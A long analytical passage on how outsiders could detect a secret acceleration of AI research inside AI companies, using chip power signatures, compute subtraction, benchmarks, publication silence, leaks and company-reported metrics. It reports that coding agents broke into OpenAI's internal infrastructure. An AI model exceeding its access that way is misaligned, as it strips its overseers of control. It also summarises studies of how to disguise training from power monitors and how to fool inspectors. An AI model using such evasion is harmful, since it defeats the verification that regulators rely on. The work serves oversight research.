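Chan and colleagues still call the evidence on compute "mixed". Several tests published in 2026 bear on whether AI researchers can economise on experiments.

In July, METR let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human programmers compete. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of AI use and experiments per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 percent. Extra AI labor was worth very little beyond a certain point, but a shortage of compute does not explain why, because the spending also covered experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think the agents ran out of easy ideas.

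*MLS-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents can allocate a limited amount of compute. Normally the agents could do three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In the experiment, they could divide the compute from two of those runs among smaller tests however they liked. They generally did worse with this added flexibility. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its compute budget. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse despite using much of its budget.

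Both models are now several generations old, and newer models seem to have better research judgement. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The *MLS-Bench* result is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers could do with scarce chips today, let alone in a year.

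Newer tests measure the same skill in more detail. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. The researcher has 40 hours on a single H100, which is more computation than the original transformer paper used. *RSIGym* (2026) lets experimenters change an AI researcher's budget while keeping everything else the same, to see how results improve with resources. Neither resembles research at the scale of a leading company, which is where people disagree about large experiments.

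Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate what it would take for progress at a leading company to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Research productivity would have to rise by at least 15 percent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, below that threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimate. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the engineers' own tasks, since an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips.

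That average covers a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest models may contribute more per point. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic was rapidly adding more.

The best evidence would come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labor and compute research teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Theory cannot replace that evidence in the meantime. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents an economic model, leaves the problem of experimental compute to future research.

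### Moving chips instead of building

In the strictest version of the bottleneck, research can go twice as fast only with twice as many chips. Even then, a company can get those chips without building anything, because it already uses most of its chips for something else. If it uses 30 percent of them for research, moving another 30 percent from other work doubles its research compute.

Companies have a lot of room to reassign the chips they already have. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips at a time when it had 400,000. Companies can also move chips within research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 percent. Eth and Davidson calculate that when a large training run ends, the same chips could run hundreds of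 thousands of copies of the finished model as researchers.

Interconnects doubts that companies would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips while they are short of chips for customers. Moving chips to research reduces revenue, which probably discourages most companies from moving very many. But a company that believed its research was about to speed up dramatically would have good reason to accept that loss. Interconnects itself says that if a little more compute brought extremely rapid progress, serving customers would become a much lower priority. That change would happen inside existing buildings, so outsiders would have to infer it from how the company uses its chips.

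A company has only so many chips to move to research. In the example, moving all of them would give it 3.3 times its original research compute, and it would then have to build or buy more to go any faster. At that point the bottleneck argument does predict construction, but outsiders would have trouble telling why the company was building.

Large data centers take years to build, so one that opens today reflects what its owner expected a few years ago. A company whose AI researchers need more chips now is more likely to rent them, outbid other customers for them, or take over sites that someone had begun for another purpose than to start a new data center.

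The other problem is that AI companies are expanding very fast for commercial reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. At fourfold growth, spending doubles every six months. If a company's researchers suddenly needed twice as many chips, it could therefore give them half a year's normal growth without building any faster than outsiders expected.

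Data centers have many ordinary customers, unlike the distilled calcium from Bitterfeld, so another large one is only weak evidence that research is accelerating. A pause in building would be just as hard to interpret, because projects can be cancelled for reasons unrelated to how much compute researchers need. In the first three months of 2026, American developers cancelled at least 20 data center projects because of local opposition.

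If the bottleneck is real, physical evidence can still set an upper limit on how much a company has accelerated. If outsiders knew that the company in the example had added no chips and had been using 30 percent of them for research, they could conclude that its research was going at most 3.3 times as fast as before. This would rule out the eightfold initial speedup in Forethought's median forecast, but not a doubling or tripling. The limit would be higher if AI researchers could get more out of each experiment, and it would rise with every new building. Outsiders also couldn't calculate it without knowing the share of chips used for research, which companies rarely publish and photographs can't show.

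## Telling research from customer service inside a data center

When a company moves chips from serving customers to research, its data centers look the same from outside, but their power use may change. Training a large model makes a site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Outsiders who could measure that rhythm might learn how much of the site is used for training, though automated research also involves much besides training.

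### The rhythm of a training run

When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and pausing to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds at each pause. Because the chips pause together, the drops add up instead of averaging out. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that these swings reach the substation and the grid connection. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest swings at hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

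Customers' requests arrive at different times and run on smaller groups of chips than training does, so *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller power swings from inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training peaks came within about 3 percent of the equipment's maximum power, while inference stayed about 21 percent below it.

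Electric utilities can pick up such rhythms without a data center's help. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of fast grid measurements by the American utility Dominion that contained a cycle repeating every 2.5 seconds. People at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Dominion also recorded a much faster oscillation, about 15 cycles a second, that came from an area full of data centers and lasted two hours. The owner of the facility confirmed that its backup power units, not training, had caused this one.

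### Readings at the chip, the substation and from orbit

The best results come from sensors next to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

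They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective disguise mixed small updates into a stream of ordinary inference, and the software caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained software to recognize the permitted work, idling and inference, on one chip and flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But an operator could spoil the check by secretly training while the inspector recorded the permitted work. In one test, 90 seconds of training in that recording made the software miss a disguised run completely, with no extra false alarms to warn the inspector.

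Both experiments needed a probe on the operator's own hardware, which an outsider would get only through a treaty or a law. A meter on the site's main supply would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software for such a meter. The software looks for power use that rises and falls about once a second, and it tracks changes in the rate of that cycle, since one overheated chip or congested cable can slow the whole run. Given five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. A billing meter that recorded one total every fifteen minutes would miss the pattern, because each total would combine about 900 cycles.

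The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13 percent of cases, but in a small experiment it needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. These detection rates come from simulated data centers, and the simulation of inference is largely the researchers' guess. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that some ordinary inference, such as running a large batch of tests overnight, may have a regular pattern similar to that of training.

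A company may also smooth out the power pulses from training for reasons unrelated to secrecy, because large swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that evens out the chips' power use and eliminated the pulses completely on a large training cluster. With the power supply that *EasyRider* proposes, the grid's load would change only gradually, over tens of seconds. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a site where training runs on chips that customers are not using, and finds that this smooths total demand. A steady load at the substation is therefore poor evidence that nobody is training a model. A second meter closer to the chips could recover the signal, but installing it would require access to the site.

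Satellites cannot detect the beat, since they photograph a site only occasionally and the beat lasts about a second. They might detect slower changes. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that from hour to hour training looks like a steady industrial load, while inference rises and falls with users' requests. Thermal images taken by day and night could in principle show whether a site's heat output follows its customers' working hours. But a site would also look steady if it served customers on several continents or filled its quiet hours with research.

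In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying workloads by their power use would probably be difficult if a determined government was trying to hide them. Newer experiments are more encouraging for a sensor on the chip, but they do little to help an observer outside the site.

### Research agents and customers' agents

Even a perfect power meter could only distinguish training from inference, and much automated research is inference. An AI agent doing research reads code, writes more code, runs experiments and studies the results. An agent working for a paying software company does nearly the same things, possibly with the same model on the same chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures this use at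 the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, which is possible because the two kinds of work are so similar.

OpenAI also says that training, high-volume inference and always-on agents have different chip, network and power requirements. If companies build specialised sites, outsiders may one day be able to tell an agent site from a chatbot site. They still would not know whom the agents were working for, just as satellite photographs of Biopreparat's fermenters could not show whether the fermenters were for vaccines or anthrax.

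Research agents also start training runs, but many of these are small. Separate runs do not pause at the same moment, so their power swings partly cancel. If 100 equal, independent runs replace one large run on the same chips, the combined swing is typically about a tenth as big.

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from inference. Before each update, the model writes long attempts at problems. This writing is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. For this reason, Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than other training does. On a power meter, a run like this could look like customer service with occasional updates. Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar disguise the hardest to detect, though here the company would not be trying to hide anything.

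### An estimate by subtraction

If outsiders can't tell what each chip is doing, they can try arithmetic, as the CIA's economists did with electricity in the Urals:

*R* = *C* − (*N* × *q*) − *T*

Here *C* is the company's total compute, *N* is the number of customer queries it handles at a time, *q* is the compute per query, and *T* is the compute used for known training runs. *R* is the remaining compute, including what goes to internal research.

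Treaty proposals use a stricter version. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, a data center keeps a register of its jobs, which inspectors check. The operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would use sensors inside the building, such as power meters, to check that the declared jobs add up to the total. An outsider without the register has to estimate every figure.

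This is easiest to try with OpenAI, because it has disclosed how much power its computing uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range reflects uncertainty about which chips OpenAI was renting and what the power figure covered.

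Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, but in a separate analysis it assumes that 40 percent went to inference. Sacra, a less reliable source, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, which is 52 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

The best evidence about known training is what companies spend on the final runs that produce their released models. Alongside the 10 percent figure for OpenAI, Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12 percent of research and development compute spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax.

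The table combines these figures, on the assumption that the yearly splits also held at the end of 2025. Compute is in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1.25 | 1.74 | 2.19 |
| Share used for customers | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| Final training runs, as a share of the rest | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| Compute left over | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

The high estimate is about two and a half times the low one, so OpenAI could have doubled its internal research compute and stayed within the range.

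The remainder also includes much more than automated research, such as experiments designed by people, models that OpenAI never released and the production of training data. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes another internal use that outsiders could easily mistake for research.

Research agents probably account for a small part of OpenAI's compute so far. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026), the heaviest users at OpenAI go through more than $7,000 worth of AI a day. At $7,000 a day each, 1,000 researchers would use about $2.6 billion worth a year at customer prices. That is 5 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, and far too little to detect by subtraction. If this use kept doubling every month, it would reach 40 percent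 in three months, and an outsider might then notice it if nothing else had changed. The calculation leaves out the experiments that the agents start, which could use more compute than the agents themselves.

The figures for customers' share came from company finances and press reports, not from observing data centers. They are yearly averages, and the split can change quickly. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 put inference at $1.8 billion out of $5.8 billion, or 31 percent. A year later the share was about 50 percent, a change that an outsider relying on the previous year's split would have missed.

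### Compute per query

Without a company's accounts, an outsider has to estimate how much compute its customers need from the number of queries and the compute each one takes. Companies often announce how many users they have, but the compute per query, *q*, depends on the size of the model and how efficiently the software runs it, which outsiders can't see.

Suppose that OpenAI's engineers had halved *q* at the end of 2025 without customers noticing. In the middle column of the table, customers would have needed 0.44 million H100-equivalents instead of 0.87 million. Moving the spare chips to research would have raised the remainder from 0.78 to 1.22 million, an increase of more than half. An outsider using the old value of *q* would still have calculated 0.78 million. *The Price of Progress* attributes a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and at that rate a halving would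 take less than eight months.

Anthropic's finances show that an outdated ratio of inference spending to revenue can badly distort an estimate of research spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $2.7 billion on inference to earn $4.5 billion in revenue, or 60 cents for each dollar, plus $4.1 billion on training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. At 60 cents per dollar, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion. Subtracting that from the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure would give a negative figure for research.

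The ratio must have fallen a long way. Better software could explain this, but so could higher prices, cheaper chips, a shift in which products customers bought, or a change in what the accounts include. OpenAI's ratio has fallen too. Fortune (2025) reports that the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users rose from 52 percent at the end of 2024 to 70 percent in October 2025. The cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell from 48 cents to 30, so an estimate using the older figure would have been 60 percent too high.

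The uncertainty is even greater for agents, which can run for hours on a single request. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open models. Someone who knew a company's exact chip count could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more about how many AI researchers it was running.

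### Building first and excess capacity

People who think a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret argue that outsiders would have trouble detecting it from data centers. If the explosion lasts only a few months, most of the construction will come before it starts, so outsiders will already be used to huge sites. And a site that serves weaker models to the public looks very much like one that runs powerful agents for the company itself.

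The argument depends on how quickly AI speeds up research. If the speedup is gradual and takes several years, companies will keep building during that time, and observers will have longer to notice something odd. But companies can also rent many existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

By the same argument, a possible clue is that a company has far more inference capacity than its public models could need. Outsiders could detect this only if the excess were very large. Suppose they know exactly how many queries OpenAI handles, but their estimate of compute per query could be half or twice the true figure. In the middle case above, they would estimate that customers need anywhere from 0.44 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure accounts for every chip the company has, so outsiders could not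 show that there was any excess. If the company tripled its compute to 5.2 million H100-equivalents while customers' use stayed the same, at least 3.5 million would have no obvious purpose.

Outsiders could therefore use excess capacity to detect a company that grew far beyond its customers' needs, but not one that moved a third of its chips from customer service to research. A company could also hide the excess by serving customers with a small model distilled from its best one. Outsiders would still assume that each query needed a large model, and so overestimate how many chips customers were using.

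OpenAI made a sudden change of this kind in July 2026, after its coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure. The News International, citing the company's disclosure, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of chip allocation by 59 percent. Anyone with fast power readings from the affected sites that month could check whether the pause was visible from outside.

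## Evidence from models, publications, staff and company reports

In August 2026, chip use for Astra, OpenAI's newest class of model, fell by 59 percent. The company had just restricted Astra to more secure computers because of its possible hacking ability. OpenAI reports that its researchers gave 17 percent more chips to other models in the same week, which made up for about 85 percent of the cut. These figures imply that total chip use in the training jobs OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent. The shift would probably not have shown up on a power meter, and outsiders know about it because OpenAI described it.

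Outsiders may also learn about other changes inside AI companies only from what the companies and their employees reveal. A company whose research speeds up should eventually have better models. It may publish less, hire differently or report on its own progress, and some of its staff will know what is happening. Unlike leaks from a chemical plant, models, papers and reports come out only when someone decides to release them.

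### One score for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. It stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assigns each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d*, then finds the values that best fit the known results. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

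1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−α(*c* − *d*)))

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose α is 0.1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 164, a model with a capability of 164 would score 50 percent and a model with a capability of 174 would score 73 percent. On an older benchmark with a difficulty of 130, the same models would score 97 and 99 percent. Nearly all the information about the best models therefore comes from a few hard benchmarks.

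Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, that was five points above the previous record, or a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

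The index is too imprecise for a five-point difference to mean much. The newsletter reported a score of 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee had earlier given 166 for the same model in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two figures probably differ because scores change when Epoch AI adds new results. In Lee's scores by subject, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering, which matters more for AI research, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167.

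### What can cause a jump

A jump on the index could come from better algorithms, more compute or the choice of release date. If 14 points correspond to a year's growth in effective compute, estimated earlier at 10- to 30-fold, five points correspond to growth of about 2.3- to 3.4-fold. Anthropic could have achieved that through better software alone, or by training with two or three times as much compute. Training compute usually takes six to nine months to grow that much.

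An outsider would need to know the size of the training run to tell these apart. Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing it in 2024. METR could rule out faster growth in compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration only because it saw the company's own figures.

Release dates can make steady progress look like a jump. If a company releases a model every three months and its best model improves by 14 points a year, each release will show a gain of 3.5 points. If the company skips a release, the next one will show a gain of 7 points, even though its research has not sped up. A company whose research has sped up can hide this by releasing a model weaker than its best, so that the gain looks normal.

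Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the apparent pace of AI progress depends on when a model is announced. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos improved on Anthropic's previous model by more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months, or over four times the usual pace. The article acknowledges that Mythos may be an outlier and that Anthropic could easily have announced it at a different time. If Anthropic had waited another two months, the same gain would have looked like a little over twice the usual pace.

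Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at hacking. The company first offered a model of the same class for general use on 9 June. If it had announced nothing until then, outsiders would have learned of the gain two months later, and Anthropic's researchers could have used the model throughout that time.

Other public evidence from early 2026 looked ordinary. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50 percent success rate, but well within the margin of error, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80 percent. Yet METR later dated the faster growth in Anthropic's scores to October 2025. If that is right, the acceleration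 had been going on for months before this measure clearly showed it.

Companies also announce results from models that outsiders cannot test. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians can check the proof, but they cannot tell from it how long the model had existed or what else it could do. OpenAI could also have kept the proof secret.

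A company's public score can stop rising for reasons unrelated to research, such as a pause in releases, even if its internal models keep getting better. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

A company that depends on customers will lose them if it keeps offering last year's model, so over a year or two the models on sale probably reflect the state of its research. Over a few months they may not, because a release, like debris from a bomb test, appears only after the event it reveals. The faster scenarios in Forethought's model could play out within those few months.

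A high score also doesn't reliably show how much research a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the time horizons converted from index scores are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents manage in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents manage. Part of this gap may arise because researchers give better agents harder and messier work, which would lower the measured horizon. Even so, an outsider estimating the amount of automated research from public scores could be wrong by a large factor.

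### Silence in the physics journals

A scientist once inferred a secret weapons program from the absence of published papers. In 1940 two young Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, were the first to prove that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. TIME reports that they did the experiment in the Moscow subway to shield it from cosmic rays.

By early 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, stationed near Voronezh. He went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and no new papers on fission by the leading American physicists, who had been publishing on it constantly two years before. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April.

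He was right. American physicists had begun to withhold their papers on fission in 1940. Their silence was an early signature, since Enrico Fermi did not achieve a chain reaction in Chicago until December 1942 and the first test came in July 1945. It was also fairly distinctive, because the war's diversion of physicists from their usual research was unlikely, on its own, to stop so many of them from publishing on the most exciting subject in their field.

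Nobody could tell from the silence how large the American effort was or how far it had got. The Americans could also have avoided the silence by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission as cover. Flyorov's letter was only one piece of evidence for the Soviet government, whose spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb.

American analysts could have learned something from Soviet journals too. After the Soviet test of 1949, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, reconstructed the early history of Soviet nuclear physics. They drew mostly on Russian scientific periodicals that had sat almost undisturbed in the Library of Congress.

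Papers from 1939 and 1940 showed that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any in the world. Soviet physicists had estimated that each fission releases two to four neutrons, close to the American figure of one to three. They had the first cyclotron on the European continent and were working on two more. In April 1940 the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a committee on uranium, about six months after the American government did. Ruggles and Kramish thought the surprising thing about the Soviet bomb was how long it took.

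Anyone who read the same periodicals in 1946 would have had good reason to doubt that the Soviets were starting from nothing. But Ruggles and Kramish were writing with hindsight. The journals showed that Soviet physicists were capable of the work, though they could not have shown how quickly the government would build reactors and enrichment plants after the war.

### Silence from companies that publish little

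Flyorov's inference worked because nuclear physicists normally published. Suppose an observer thinks a research group has a 10 percent chance of doing secret work, and that 95 percent of groups doing such work publish nothing. If only 10 percent of other groups publish nothing, silence raises the observer's estimate from 10 to about 51 percent. If 90 percent of other groups publish nothing, silence raises it only to 10.5 percent.

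AI companies are much closer to the second case. They keep their best training methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so a company that had just found a much better one would look no different from outside. Analysts can still use papers to learn who works on what, as Ruggles and Kramish did. A well-known researcher who stays at a company but stops publishing may have moved to secret work or to a product team.

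A change in a company's publishing habits would be more informative than silence alone. If a company had published the same measurements every quarter and then stopped, outsiders would have good reason to ask why. Such habits are still rare. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to keep tracking signs of AI-driven self-improvement but gave no date for its next update, so outsiders could not tell if the update was late.

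### What employees know and how many there are

After defecting, Vladimir Pasechnik told Western governments what Biopreparat's buildings were for, and an AI researcher could similarly reveal what a data center is used for. Researchers know which models their company uses internally, and many know roughly how it divides its chips.

However, a leaker would have trouble telling outsiders anything both new and convincing. OpenAI already states publicly that agents are speeding up its research. An anonymous post saying the same would add little, and people might take it for marketing. A leaker would need documents, such as internal test results or logs of what the agents had done.

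Employees may also be unsure themselves. METR writes that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the company's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Pasechnik knew that his institute worked on weapons, but an AI researcher can know every detail of a project without knowing whether the company as a whole is moving 1.3 times or three times as fast as it was a year ago.

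Some people also argue that automated research will leave fewer human witnesses. A small team could direct thousands of AI researchers, which cannot resign, go home or talk to a journalist. The company could read everything the AIs write and erase their memories. It could also use AI to monitor the remaining staff for leaks and keep each team from learning what the others are doing.

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose that each employee who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody talks within four months is then about 96 percent with 1,000 such employees and about 15 percent with 50. Real employees do not decide independently, since they talk to each other and react to the same events, but a short period of rapid progress known to a few dozen people could plausibly stay secret.

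AI companies are not in that position yet. In OpenAI's data from 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what coding agents did, and people set the research priorities. In the six months before the company's September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which gave the people who intervened firsthand knowledge of the work.

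Automation also creates records that human research does not. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. Outsiders without access gain nothing from these logs, and the company can delete them. But the logs might more than make up for the loss of human witnesses if an inspector has a right to see them.

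Outsiders can observe hiring more easily than they can find a leaker, because many researchers list their employer on LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues propose the number of AI researchers, broken down by team and seniority, as one measure of automation. A company may need fewer people as AI does more of the work, but headcount also depends on funding and the job market. People can also become more valuable just before full automation, when the few tasks only they can do limit the pace of everything else, so an accelerating company might hire faster for a while.

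Headcount can also miss a large change completely. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, though an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's.

### Measurements that companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research. Apart from headcount, the two most useful for detecting acceleration are the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending.

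The distribution of compute among training, experiments, internal AI agents and service to customers would give outsiders the main figure they otherwise have to estimate by subtraction. The ratio of internal to customer use helps distinguish automation from ordinary growth. If a company uses 5 percent of its chips for internal agents and 50 percent for customers, the ratio is one to ten. It stays the same if the company doubles in size and both uses double. If internal agents grow to 15 percent while customers stay at 50, the ratio triples, and growth in the customer business cannot explain the change.

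A more efficient way of running agents would make the comparison unreliable, because the company could then get more research from the same chips. This is also among the measures companies least want to publish, since competitors could use it to learn how much compute a company has and how productively it uses that compute.

The capital share is

compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending

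and should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. If a company spends $700 million on compute for research and $300 million on salaries and everything else, the share is 70 percent. If it doubles its compute spending to run more agents, the share rises to 82 percent. But the share would rise by the same amount if the company spent the money on one enormous training run, or if chip prices doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the two measures to see whether the extra money went to training or to inference.

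They also suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but would make it hard to spot one company pulling ahead. If one of five equal companies tripled its use of internal agents, the industry total would rise by 40 percent, the same as if all five had increased their use by 40 percent.

Even complete and accurate figures might come too late, because most of these measures record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI does nearly everything but still has to wait for people to choose the direction of research. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measurements. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention, and recommend that outside groups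 check the figures.

### OpenAI's figures

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, compares the company's use of agents with its labor costs, which is close to a capital share. The table combines figures from this report, as given by EconoTimes, with some from OpenAI's September report. Hours are the time a person would need for the task, and dollar amounts are at customer prices.

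| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours that agents completed without help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours that agents completed without help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Agents were therefore still weak in one of the areas where outsiders would find improvement hardest to see, because better code of this kind can get more out of the same chips.

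These are some of the best public data on automated research, but they do not show how much faster OpenAI is progressing. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the success rates do not isolate changes in ability. The dollar amounts can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models. OpenAI also reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since January 2025, but its compute supply had grown a lot over that period. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures.

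One survey question comes closer to measuring the value of agents. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That figure is plausible, but the question was hypothetical and the researchers have no practice in judging such trades.

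METR (2026) criticised similar evidence from Anthropic in a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica notes that the benchmark data covered both released and unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

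The most important measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

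METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace were 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that rate. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. No photograph, power reading or public benchmark could have supported even a rough estimate of AI's share.

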